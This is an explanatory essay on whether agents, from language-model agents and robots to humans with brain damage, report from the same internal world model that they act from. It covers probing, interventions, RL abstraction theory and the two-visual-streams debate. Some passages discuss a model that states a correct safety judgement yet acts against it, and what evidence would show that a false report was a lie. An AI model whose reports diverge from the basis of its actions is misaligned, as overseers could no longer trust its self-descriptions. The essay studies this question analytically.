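# Do agents report and act from the same internal model of the world?

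## What does it mean to report from one model and act from another?

An agent that can talk can use what it knows about its surroundings both to answer questions about them and to act in them. Neuroscientists who study brain damage and visual illusions have disputed that people use a single internal model of the world for both, and AI researchers now dispute this for language models and robots. If the models are separate, an agent could describe its situation correctly and still lack what it needs to behave sensibly in it.

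Suppose someone asks a delivery robot in an office building whether the door to room 12 is locked. The robot correctly says that it is, then drives into the door a few seconds later. A person watching from the corridor couldn't tell whether the robot has one model of the corridor and something went wrong between that model and the wheels, or whether it answered from one model and drove from another.

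Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar case from an experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had a language model (a network trained to predict text) steer a marker through a 9 × 9 grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three decisions, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but chose that direction anyway. Three cases are few, and the researchers asked their questions in a separate run from the one in which the model chose its move, so the correct answers may rest on information the model did not use when choosing.

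### The basic terms

The robot is an *agent*, a system that takes in observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a stricter test, that the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If the wires to the robot's wheels were crossed, it would, with some retraining, come to steer differently, whereas a rock rolling down the same corridor would not adapt to a change in how its motion affected the world. A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, engineers add ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions it picks and feeds back the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness.

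A *world model* is the internal information an agent has about the state of its surroundings and their dynamics, meaning how they change. People use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says it is applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and adds that even a rule for choosing actions can contain a model implicitly. The broad sense is enough for the robot. The state includes the fact that door 12 is locked, and the dynamics include the fact that a locked door stays shut when something pushes it.

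Agents seldom have direct access to the true state of the world, so they work from an estimate, which *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls a belief state. This estimate can be badly wrong. *Agents Modeling the World*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a robot that tracks its position only by adding up its own movements. Each wheel slip adds a small error, and the accumulated errors soon make the position estimate useless.

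A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that turns an agent's situation into an action. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. For the robot, h is everything its camera has recorded and every move it has made since leaving the mail room, g is delivering a parcel to room 12, and π assigns probabilities to driving on, turning and waiting. This definition doesn't require the policy to consult a world model that the agent keeps up to date. For example, the textbook describes purely reactive systems, which map sensor readings directly to actions.

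A *report* is an answer the agent gives about the world or itself, in words or by another agreed signal, such as a red lamp that means "locked". A *judgement* is a report that evaluates something. "The door is locked" is a plain report, and "driving into the door is not allowed" is a judgement.

A *representation* is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something. Suppose the robot's battery voltage dips every time it has pushed against a locked door. The voltage then carries information about locks, even if nothing in the robot uses it that way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) draws this distinction with an example from the brain. Activity in the first visual area of the cortex directly indicates patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes it as information about objects in the environment. So what the rest of the system does with a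 pattern matters, as well as what the pattern correlates with.

### Three arrangements

Suppose first that the robot has a *shared* representation of the door, z, and two readers, which are parts of the system that turn a representation into an output. One reader computes the answer, R(z), and the other computes the wheel command, A(z). If a smudged camera makes z wrong, both outputs go wrong in matching ways, so the robot answers "unlocked" and drives at the door. The same should happen if an engineer changes z from locked to unlocked by hand. The original crash is still possible, because A may be a bad function that uses the door's position and ignores the lock.

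With *separate* representations, the same camera image feeds z₁, which the robot uses to answer questions, and z₂, which it uses to drive. Either can be wrong alone, so the robot can answer "locked" from an accurate z₁ while z₂ wrongly represents the doorway as open. Editing z₁ changes the answer but not the robot's path, and editing z₂ does the reverse. A smudged camera still corrupts both, so answers and actions that go wrong together are weak evidence of a shared representation.

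The representations can also *overlap*. Perhaps the door's position is stored in a part that both readers use, while its lock status is stored in a part that only the answering reader uses. Editing the position would then change both the answer and the path, while editing the lock status would change only the answer. A mistaken world model would produce matching errors about some facts and mismatched errors about others, so testing a single fact would mislead a researcher about the whole. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports partial overlap between the representations of safety judgements and action preferences in three language models.

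The distinction between shared and separate representations is less firm than it sounds. Let z be a list of two numbers, and let R use only the first and A only the second. One engineer may call this a single representation of which R and A each use a part, and another may call it two representations stored side by side. No experiment on the robot could decide between them, because the engineers agree about everything the robot will do. Experiments can show which changes affect which output, and most of the interesting disagreements can be restated as questions about those effects.

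Control engineering also gives a reason to expect an agent to report and act from at least partly different models. The textbook calls a control problem separable if the agent can first find the best model of the world and then use that model to find the best action. Most control problems are not separable, and which model is best usually depends on what the agent will use it for. A model that is good for steering through a corridor could therefore be poor for answering questions about the corridor.

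### Looking inside a network

If the robot runs on a neural network, its memory holds long lists of numbers rather than a line that reads "door 12: locked". These lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from the list it receives and adds the update to that list, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. After three layers the list is h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃, where h₀ encodes the input and each u is one layer's contribution. Whatever layer 1 adds about the door is therefore still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. This running sum is well suited to holding a shared representation, but it also has room for separate ones. The model that Okcu and colleagues studied keeps 2,880 numbers for every fragment of text,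 so one direction (a fixed pattern of proportions among those numbers) could encode lock status for answering and another could encode it for acting.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one fact from this activity. For the robot, the researcher would record the activity in front of several hundred doors, note which doors were locked, fit the classifier to most of the recordings and test it on the rest. Success on the held-out doors would show information availability, meaning that the lock status can be read from the activity. It would not show that the robot uses that information, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers* as a limit of probing in general. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes three digits i, j and k, computes the three internal numbers i + j, i + j + k and k, and outputs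 only the second. Given 2, 3 and 4, it computes 5, 9 and 4 and outputs 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first internal number, but replacing that 5 with 500 leaves the output at 9 because the output doesn't depend on it.

Probes can mislead in other ways. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding an answer already present in the model's activity. A simple linear probe may miss information that a more flexible one would recover, so its failure does not show that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) covers both problems. A probe may also detect a feature that merely accompanied its target in the training examples. *Representation in large language models* discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested probes meant to detect truth in a language model's activity. The probes did badly on negated statements,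 which suggests that they were detecting such a feature instead of truth. Similarly, a probe meant to detect locked doors from a robot's internal activity could detect grey doors instead if all the locked doors in its training set were grey.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to internal activity, made to see what it causes. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a clear example in a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A probe reads the state of the board from the network's activity. The experimenters then alter the activity until the probe reads a board that differs by one tile, which changes the set of legal moves. If the network's predictions fit the altered board and not the original one, the representation had a causal effect on them. The equivalent for the robot is to change its internal representation from "locked" to "unlocked" and observe both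 its answer and its movement.

Interventions that have no effect are harder to interpret. Okcu and colleagues could read fairly well from their model's activity how settled its choice of move was (a rank correlation of 0.77 on held-out data). They then pushed the activity at the same site in a direction associated with a particular move. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random push of equal size. They conclude only that these edits failed to control the action, not that the model leaves the information unused. A different edit at another layer might succeed.

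### Present, in control, or in a place of its own

A lot of confusion comes from mixing up three claims about the robot. The first is that lock status is *present* in its activity, which a probe can support. The second is that lock status *controls* an output. This requires an intervention, and each output needs its own test, since an edit that flips the answer may not affect the driving. The third and strongest claim is that the information behind the answer is in a *distinct place* from the information behind the driving. This requires at least one edit that changes the answer but not the driving, another that changes the driving but not the answer, and some reason to think that nobody has overlooked a further copy.

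That last condition is hard to meet. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models, where researchers found a single direction in the activity that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. The finding does not rule out another representation of refusal elsewhere in the network. A "place" also need not be a separate region of the network. The same artificial neurons often help represent many unrelated things, so two representations may occupy the same neurons and differ only in direction.

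Researchers can rarely edit neural activity so precisely in people, so they often look instead for a *double dissociation*, in which one case loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. Two damaged robots would show a double dissociation if the first could correctly say which doors were locked but drove into them, and the second steered around locked doors but couldn't say which ones were locked. Researchers dispute how much such a pair proves about whether the two abilities depend on separate parts.

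### Why a mismatch is not in itself a lie

The robot's answer about the door was true, and its mistake was in how it drove. The crash therefore doesn't show that the robot lied, which usually means asserting something one believes to be false, typically in order to mislead. Nor does it show what the robot "really" believed, because Okcu and colleagues list three ordinary sources for a mistake of this kind. The agent may misrepresent its current state. For example, after enough wheel slip, the robot's position estimate could put it at door 11, which is open, while its record of door 12 is accurate. The agent may also have the wrong preferences, perhaps because training rewarded fast deliveries so heavily that pushing at doors earns more reward on average. Or it may have the right information and the right preferences, but they fail to determine its action.

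The reverse mismatch can also occur without deception. In the separate arrangement, if z₁ is out of date and z₂ is not, the robot may answer "unlocked" and then steer around the locked door. This looks worse because the report is false while the behaviour fits the truth, but the mismatch alone doesn't show that the robot lied. An investigator would also need evidence that the process behind the answer used the information that the door was locked, and that it produced the false answer because of the effect on the listener. Okcu and colleagues similarly caution that they use "belief" and "preference" as names for things they measured, and ask readers not to infer human-like cognition or intention from these terms.

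## Is what an agent needs in order to act enough to report from?

An agent can often act well on much less information than it would need to answer questions about its surroundings. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have worked out fairly precisely how much a model can leave out and still serve a given purpose.

Their standard setting is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the current state contains everything relevant to predicting what comes next. The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on.

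Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a lamp on the wall. After every step the lamp turns red or green at random, whatever the agent does. Stepping left from cell 1 leaves the agent where it is, and stepping right from cell 3 takes it out of the corridor, earns a reward of 1 and ends the walk. Three cells and two colours make six states. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

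### What an abstraction can throw away

A *state abstraction* sorts states into classes, and the agent then treats all the states in a class alike. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged the known kinds of abstraction from finest to coarsest. Three of them matter here:

- An abstraction that preserves the *dynamics and rewards* puts two states together only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each class with the same probability.
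- An abstraction that preserves the *optimal values* puts two states together only if every action is worth the same in both, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- An abstraction that preserves only the *best action* puts states together whenever a single action is optimal in all of them.

The best action in the corridor is always to step right, so one class is enough. The agent needs no information about where it is, let alone about the lamp.

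Preserving the optimal values requires three classes of states, one for each cell, because stepping right is worth 0.81 in cell 1, 0.9 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 3. The lamp's colour doesn't affect these values. An agent that must also report the colour has to distinguish all six states.

Three classes are also enough for an abstraction that preserves the dynamics, even though the lamp is part of the world and changes over time. If the classes ignore the lamp everywhere, cell 2 with a red lamp and cell 2 with a green lamp give the same rewards and lead to the same classes with the same probabilities. So an agent could predict everything that affects its reward without error and still have no information about the colour of the lamp in front of it.

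If the rules change so that leaving the corridor is rewarded only when the lamp is green, the colour matters in cell 3, where the agent should step back and try again if the lamp is red. It still doesn't matter in cells 1 and 2, because the lamp will change at random before the agent gets to the exit. Four classes now preserve the values. An agent with exactly those four classes could report the colour correctly in cell 3 but would have nothing to base a report on in cells 1 and 2. Someone who tested its reports only at the exit would greatly overestimate their reliability.

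These counts show what an agent can lose and still do the task, but a real agent may well keep more. If a neural network steers through the corridor by camera, every image includes the lamp's colour, and a probe might find that colour in the network's activity even though the task doesn't require it. But good performance in the corridor doesn't guarantee that the colour is there.

### Models that only have to predict value

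Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea from sorting states to learning models. Their definition uses the *Bellman operator*, which takes a guess v about how good each state is and revises it by looking one step ahead:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here the policy π supplies the action A, and the model supplies the next state S′. Applying the operator repeatedly turns any initial guess into the policy's true value. Two models are *value equivalent*, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v, if the operator gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets.

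Suppose the agent in the original corridor has learned a false model in which the lamp never changes colour. It stands in cell 1 under a green lamp and considers a step to the right. If v depends only on the cell, the false model and the true one give the same result. If v is instead 1 under a green lamp and 0 under a red one, the true model gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the false model gives 0.9. The corridor task uses only functions that depend only on the cell, so the agent's mistake about the lamp will never hurt its performance, and training on the task will never correct it.

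Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions to the sets used to define equivalence shrinks the class of equivalent models until only the true model is left. In a world with six states and two actions, two suitable policies and six suitable functions are enough to identify the true model. At most three of those six functions can depend only on the cell.

They present this freedom as an advantage. A small model that tries to predict every transition may use its limited capacity on things like the lamp. They also prove that the usual method, fitting the model to the transitions the agent has observed, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), also lists the ability to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage of such models. Ignoring it is sensible if the agent only has to act, but it removes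 the sort of fact that somebody might later ask about.

Grimm and colleagues list MuZero among the successes that their principle helps explain. MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, and it also plays Atari games. It encodes the current situation as a list of numbers. A learned function takes this list and a proposed action and returns the next list and a predicted reward. Another function computes a value and move probabilities from each list. Training runs the model forward for several imagined steps and penalises errors in the rewards, values and move probabilities. It doesn't penalise the model if the board can't be reconstructed from the list.

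In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that the model MuZero learns is generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and that it becomes less accurate as the policy differs more from the one that gathered the training data. They trained agents on three small problems: 30 on balancing a pole on a cart, 30 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sample of states, they compared the rewards a policy would actually collect over a limited number of steps with the rewards the learned model predicted.

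The agents still played better when they planned with the model than when they followed their policy network alone. Some of that gain may come from the value network, which planning also uses. He and colleagues found that MuZero's policy network steers the search towards moves the agent already favours. The model is more accurate for those moves, which is another reason its errors do so little harm.

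People can ask about behaviour that a good Breakout player avoids, such as "What would happen if you let the ball drop?" MuZero can't answer questions, but it seems fairly safe to infer that a question-answering system built on a model like MuZero's would answer this kind unreliably, because the problem lies in the predictions themselves and not in putting them into words.

### The case that general agents must have a world model

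The corridor agent needs to represent very little of its world because it has only one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a wide enough range of goals must represent more. The paper contrasts this result with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's well-known proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations of it.

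The theorem applies when the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The corridor meets these conditions if the agent goes back to cell 1 after leaving instead of stopping. The agent must also see the full state and not choose its actions at random.

The agent must also be good at many goals. A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

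Given all this, an outsider who sees only the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The experimenter offers the agent bets. In an example without the lamp, the floor in cell 1 is wet, so stepping right from there succeeds only 70% of the time. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two branches, and the agent can meet the goal through either one. It can step left first and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts to step right from cell 1, or it can step right first and then succeed more than k times in ten attempts. The first step only shows which branch the agent has chosen. The agent can't make the floor less slippery, so the best it can do is pick the likelier branch.

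With k = 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so a good agent steps right. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62%, so it steps left. The experimenter sees the choice switch at k = 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10.

A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21. If δ is 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.15 for ten attempts and about 0.015 for a thousand. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand attempts still allow an error of about 0.001, which is as large as the probability itself. Richens and colleagues accept that agents of limited skill need not learn such transitions.

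They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

This doesn't contradict the corridor example, because the theorem's family of goals includes goals about the lamp, such as arriving in cell 2 under a green light at most four times in ten attempts. No agent could do well on all of these goals while ignoring the lamp. Adding goals here has much the same effect as adding functions v does for Grimm and colleagues. In both cases, the agent has to get right only what the goals or functions test.

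*Myopic* agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action, are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent don't narrow down what the transition probabilities could be. The agent only needs to pick the action most likely to reach the target immediately. If all actions are equally likely to reach it, any choice is perfect, whether that probability is 1% or 99%.

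Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that a controller must have a deterministic policy, although people often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system. A deterministic policy could be the same action in every state, so by the theorem's standard "always step right" would count as a model of the corridor.

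Later work relaxes several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the full state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over the test goals. The idea is that when one branch of a bet is much more likely to succeed than the other, an agent can't choose the worse branch often and still do well. If the branches succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, an agent that falls only 5% short of the best possible result must be choosing the worse branch less than 9% of the time.

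### From recoverable to reportable

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent's policy encodes a world model, in the sense that somebody could extract one from the agent's choices. They don't claim that the agent could tell us what is in the model, and they say explicitly that their proof doesn't establish how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows.

A policy can be written out as a table with one row for every goal, each giving the agent's first move. Someone could recover the 0.7 for the wet floor from this table by looking through the eleven rows for k = 0 to 10 to see where "right" turns into "left". But 0.7 doesn't appear in any row, so a speaking component that had access only to the row for the agent's current goal couldn't work it out.

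No real agent works from such a table. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so the table would soon be too large for any computer. A network that does well on so many goals presumably stores something compact, perhaps a number close to 0.7 that it reuses wherever the wet floor matters. An engineer might then train a component to read that number out. I think this is the best reason to expect that general agents will have something to report from, but it depends on the need for compact storage, which isn't part of the theorem. Compact storage also wouldn't by itself connect the number to any words.

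An agent that can't see the full state may act well without knowing enough to report on that state. Cifuentes considers a world in which every state looks the same to the agent. His theorem still applies, so a good agent's bets still reveal the transition probabilities. After its first move, though, the agent may wander at random, and it can achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. Its opening bet depends on how the hidden world behaves, but it couldn't report which state it was in. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can act optimally without any information about the hidden world.

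Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own model, which may be false, and show that the same procedure then recovers that model instead of the true dynamics. Suppose a delivery robot answers questions from one representation and drives from another. The procedure would recover the one it drives from, because it uses only the robot's choices between goals. The robot's answers could come from a better model without affecting the result.

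The method can therefore also underestimate what an agent knows. As Richens and colleagues note, an agent may have learned a good model and still choose badly because it plans badly, in which case a probe of its internal activity may find knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. A robot that correctly says the door is locked and then drives into it could be an example.

Even perfect transition probabilities would leave some ordinary questions unanswered. Suppose the agent slips while stepping right, and someone asks whether it would also have slipped if it had stepped left. In one corridor, the same patch of water causes slips in both directions. In another, each direction has its own patch, and the patches come and go independently. Each action can have the same probability of slipping in both corridors, but the right answer differs. Nayebi proves that knowing the effects of each action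 isn't enough in general to answer questions of this kind. Answering them also requires a model of the hidden causes that the actions share.

Nayebi's proofs include something close to a report. Along with each action, the agent emits a "report bit", an L or an R that records which of two predictions it is betting on and has no effect on the environment. Because the bets count towards its score, an agent that does well on them must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. If designers want an agent that can say what colour the lamp is, the dependable way is to ask it during training and score the answers.

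That would put the colour somewhere in the agent, though not necessarily anywhere that affects how it moves. Nayebi also finds that tests that fall into separate blocks favour modular internal information, meaning roughly that the information divides along the same lines as the tests. Questions about a corridor and trips through it might be two such blocks, depending on how much they have in common. In the original corridor they have almost nothing in common, because the lamp matters to the questions but the best move is always to the right.

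## Do people see with one system and guide their hands with another?

The best-known evidence that a person can report from one representation and act from another comes from a woman known as DF. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a poorly vented water heater put her in a coma and damaged her brain by depriving it of oxygen. When she woke, she could no longer recognise common objects, or even her husband, by sight. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, report that she still saw colours and textures fairly well but couldn't identify the simplest geometric figures. Neurologists call this condition visual form agnosia.

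### What DF could and couldn't do

*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes an early test that used an upright disc with a large slot in it, turned to a random angle. DF's attempts to describe the slot's angle bore little or no relation to the real one. But she had no difficulty pushing her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away. Video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it started to move.

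To check whether she could see the slot's angle but not put it into words, the experimenters asked her to tilt a card to match it while keeping her arm still. She couldn't do that either, although she posted the same card accurately. So her difficulty extended to reports she made with her hand.

The tests with blocks make the same comparison for width. The blocks had the same surface area, weight, colour and texture, and differed only in width and length. When people reach for an object, their finger and thumb open wider than the object, are furthest apart about three quarters of the way there, and then close on it. This widest opening, the *maximum grip aperture*, grows with the width of the object, so it shows what width the brain has prepared for before the hand touches anything. DF's maximum grip aperture grew with the width of the block. On other trials she had to show the block's width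 by holding the same finger and thumb that far apart, and her estimates were unrelated to its actual width.

Whitwell and his co-authors compared results from several such studies using the slope of the response, which is how many millimetres the fingers open for each extra millimetre of block. DF's slopes for grasping were modestly but reliably shallower than healthy people's, and her slopes for estimating were essentially zero.

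Damage elsewhere in the brain can produce the reverse pattern. People with *optic ataxia* have trouble guiding their hands by sight, even though they may perceive objects well. Milner describes a patient, R.V., with damage to both parietal lobes, which lie towards the top and back of the brain. R.V. and DF both tried to pick up flat, irregular, pebble-like shapes that are secure only when gripped at suitable opposite points. DF gripped the shapes at stable points but couldn't tell them apart. R.V. told them apart easily, but she put her fingers in the wrong places and the shapes often slipped from her grasp.

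### Milner and Goodale's theory

Most visual information enters the cortex at the back of the head and then follows two main routes. The *ventral stream* runs down into the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the *dorsal stream* runs up into the parietal lobe. Ungerleider and Mishkin, who worked with monkeys, had proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. In 1992, Goodale and Milner proposed instead that the ventral stream produces what people see and can report, while the dorsal stream guides their movements. On this account, both streams would need information about an object's shape and position.

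The connections of the two streams fit this division. As Milner explains, the dorsal stream has direct pathways to structures that control the eye muscles and limbs. The ventral stream has few or no such pathways and instead connects with areas involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

When someone picks up a cup from a crowded table, the dorsal stream has to compute the cup's actual width, so that the hand opens far enough, and its position relative to the person's body. MacNeil and Enns (2024), in *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, call this an observer-based frame of reference. The plates around the cup matter only if they get in the way. The ventral stream uses a world-based frame, in which the cup is larger than the spoon and beside the jug, and these relations still hold when the person walks round the table. The dorsal stream computes the measurements for a movement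 just before the person makes it and keeps them only briefly, which makes sense because they are soon out of date. The ventral stream stores a description of the cup that the person can use later.

DF's depth perception gives some independent support for the difference in frames. *Effects of cortical damage on binocular depth perception* (Bridge, 2016) describes tests of how she used disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes. Absolute disparity depends on an object's position relative to the point where the eyes are aimed, while relative disparity compares one object with another. DF used absolute disparity at least as well as untrained healthy people, but a reference object, which normally makes such judgements more precise, didn't help her. Bridge thinks it reasonable to attribute her use of absolute disparity to her less damaged dorsal stream. If that is right, the dorsal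 stream can sometimes supply information for a judgement, which complicates the theory a little.

### What happens when the action is delayed or mimed

If the dorsal stream keeps its measurements only briefly, DF should lose her ability to match her grip to an object's width when she has to wait. Experimenters showed her an object, took it away, and asked her to reach out as if it were still there. After a two-second delay, her grip no longer varied with the object's width. Healthy people's grip still varied with width after 30 seconds.

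Poor memory doesn't explain this. When DF pretended to pick up an orange, she opened her hand wider than when she pretended to pick up a strawberry. With her eyes closed, she could also show a width of 5 cm as accurately as other people. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale argue that a mimed grasp draws on a stored percept of the object, and that DF had none to store because she never perceived the object's shape. She could mime picking up the fruit because she had older memories of it.

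Delay also makes her pointing less accurate. According to Milner, her errors in pointing at small lights to either side were similar to those of healthy people when she responded at once, but three times as large after ten seconds. In healthy volunteers, magnetic stimulation over a dorsal area involved in grasping disrupted both immediate and delayed grasps, while stimulation over the ventral area that DF has lost disrupted only delayed ones. These results are good evidence that a delayed grasp needs both streams.

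Even in healthy people, mimed grasps differ from real ones. MacNeil and Enns report that they tend to be slower, often have a smaller maximum opening, and show little of the closing movement that comes before contact with a real object. Some of these differences remain when people mime right beside a visible object. On the original theory, a mimed grasp is therefore closer to a report than to an action, although the same muscles produce it. MacNeil and Enns say that researchers increasingly think both streams contribute to miming, which makes it a less pure measure of perception than the original theory implied.

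### Is DF's grasping really visual, and is her dorsal stream intact?

Schenk proposed in 2012 that DF's grasping depends on touch. He had her reach behind a mirror to where a block appeared to be, but nothing was there. Her grip no longer varied with the width of the block she saw. He concluded that she normally makes up for poor vision by using what her fingers feel at the end of each grasp to adjust the next one.

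Whitwell and colleagues replied that reaching for a block that isn't there is a kind of miming, which DF can't do. They repeated the experiment with a real block behind the mirror. Its width never changed, while the width of the block she saw varied from trial to trial. Touch therefore gave her no information about the width she saw, but her grip still followed that width well. They also let her pick up each block immediately after estimating its width, and her estimates didn't improve. These results are hard to reconcile with Schenk's account, but they suggest that her grasping needs some contact at the end of the movement, even if that contact carries no information about width.

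DF was first thought to have lost much of her ventral stream and kept her dorsal stream, but later scans showed damage in both. Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, tested whether the dorsal damage affected her behaviour. DF and nine healthy women pointed at red dots that appeared at twelve positions on a touch screen. When DF could look towards the dots, she was as accurate as the others in all but one condition. When she had to keep her eyes on a central cross, she made large errors with both hands and on both sides. People with optic ataxia make similar errors, so Hesse and her co-authors concluded that DF has both kinds of damage and that her preserved abilities need a new explanation.

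Whitwell, Milner and Goodale agree that she has this damage and accept much of what follows from it. They attribute her pointing errors to a damaged area between the parietal and occipital lobes, which other evidence links to reaching for things away from the centre of gaze. They argue that her grasping relies on a dorsal area further forward. Brain scans show strong activity there when she grasps, although the ventral area for object shape appears to be destroyed on both sides.

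This is a reasonable defence of the main finding, because damage to the dorsal stream can't explain why DF grasps a block well but then fails to show its width. But it weakens the contrast between her and patients with optic ataxia. Away from the centre of gaze, she misreaches much as they do. In central vision, where she does best, many of them, though not all, also reach fairly normally.

DF's actions aren't quite normal in central vision either. Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new volunteers. She was slightly worse than them at posting the card and chose poorer grip points on the pebble-like shapes. But the gap between her actions and her perceptual judgements was far larger than theirs.

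### Do illusions fool the eye but not the hand?

DF is one person with widespread brain damage, so researchers have looked for the same split in healthy people. Most have used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks larger when small circles surround it and smaller when large circles surround it. If the ventral stream compares things with their surroundings and the dorsal stream measures them directly, the illusion should affect how large people say the disc is but not how far they open their hand to grasp it.

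Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale tested this in 1995 with two solid discs side by side, one among small circles and the other among large ones. As Briscoe (2014) describes the task in *Do intentions for action penetrate visual experience?*, people had to pick up the left disc if the two looked the same size and the right one if they looked different, so each trial measured both a judgement and a grasp. Their choice of disc followed the size illusion created by the circles, but their grip was less affected.

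In this experiment, the illusion changed the 14 participants' grip aperture by 1.6 mm on average. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* (2022) puts this at about 65% of the effect on their judgements. The data therefore don't show that grasping is immune to the illusion, though researchers often cite the experiment as proof that it is.

Franz and colleagues argued that even the remaining gap came from the way the experiment compared the two tasks. People judged the discs by comparing one that looked too large with one that looked too small, whereas grasping involved only one disc. Franz's group found that comparing two such discs directly makes the illusion about 50% larger than the sum of its effects when people compare each disc separately with a neutral one. Correcting for this would raise the effect on grip from 65% to about 98% of the effect on judgment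 (0.65 × 1.5 ≈ 0.98).

Their other objection concerned the task in which people show an object's size with finger and thumb. People exaggerate differences in size when they do this. In one experiment they opened their fingers 1.6 mm further for every extra millimetre of disc size. If an illusion makes a disc look 1 mm larger, they will open their fingers about 1.6 mm further, and a researcher who compares this with the illusion's effect on grip will wrongly conclude that the illusion affects perception more. Dividing each effect by the slope of that response to actual size corrects for this.

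Defenders of the theory replied that the dorsal stream might treat the circles as obstacles. In the usual display, the large circles leave a gap of about a finger's width around the disc, and the small circles leave a much narrower one. People would fit their fingers into the wide gap, which keeps the grip small, but open their hand around the whole display when the gap is too narrow. This would look like an effect of the illusion but have nothing to do with perceived size.

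Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, designed an experiment to decide between the two explanations. They had the design reviewed and accepted before collecting any data, then ran the experiment in four laboratories with 36 people in each. The discs were 28, 30 or 32 mm wide. The circles were small or large and close to or far from the disc, in all four combinations. Special glasses blocked the participants' view once their fingers had moved 20 mm, so they couldn't correct their grip by watching it.

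With the traditional displays, the grip opened 1.15 mm wider when the disc was among small, near circles than when it was among large, far ones. The decisive comparison was between small, distant circles and large, close ones, because the grip should have been wider with the large, close circles if people were avoiding obstacles. It was half a millimetre wider with the small, distant circles, as expected if the illusion affected grasping. After correction for the slopes, the traditional illusion had practically the same effect on grasping as on a standard task in which people matched the disc to one of a series of printed circles.

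Kopiske and his co-authors also gave each person two discs that differed in real size by 3.9% on average but looked about equal in their surroundings. If real size guided people's grip, their grip should have differed by about as much between the two discs. After correction, it differed by about 1%. The sizes people perceived also differed by about 1%, because the match wasn't perfect.

The evidence from individual differences was weaker. If one estimate of size guides both tasks, people who are more susceptible to the illusion when they judge size should also be more susceptible when they grasp. Five of nine correlations between grasping and the perceptual tasks were statistically reliable, and most were small. Noisy measurements of a single estimate would produce roughly this pattern, but it wouldn't convince someone with good reason to believe there are two estimates.

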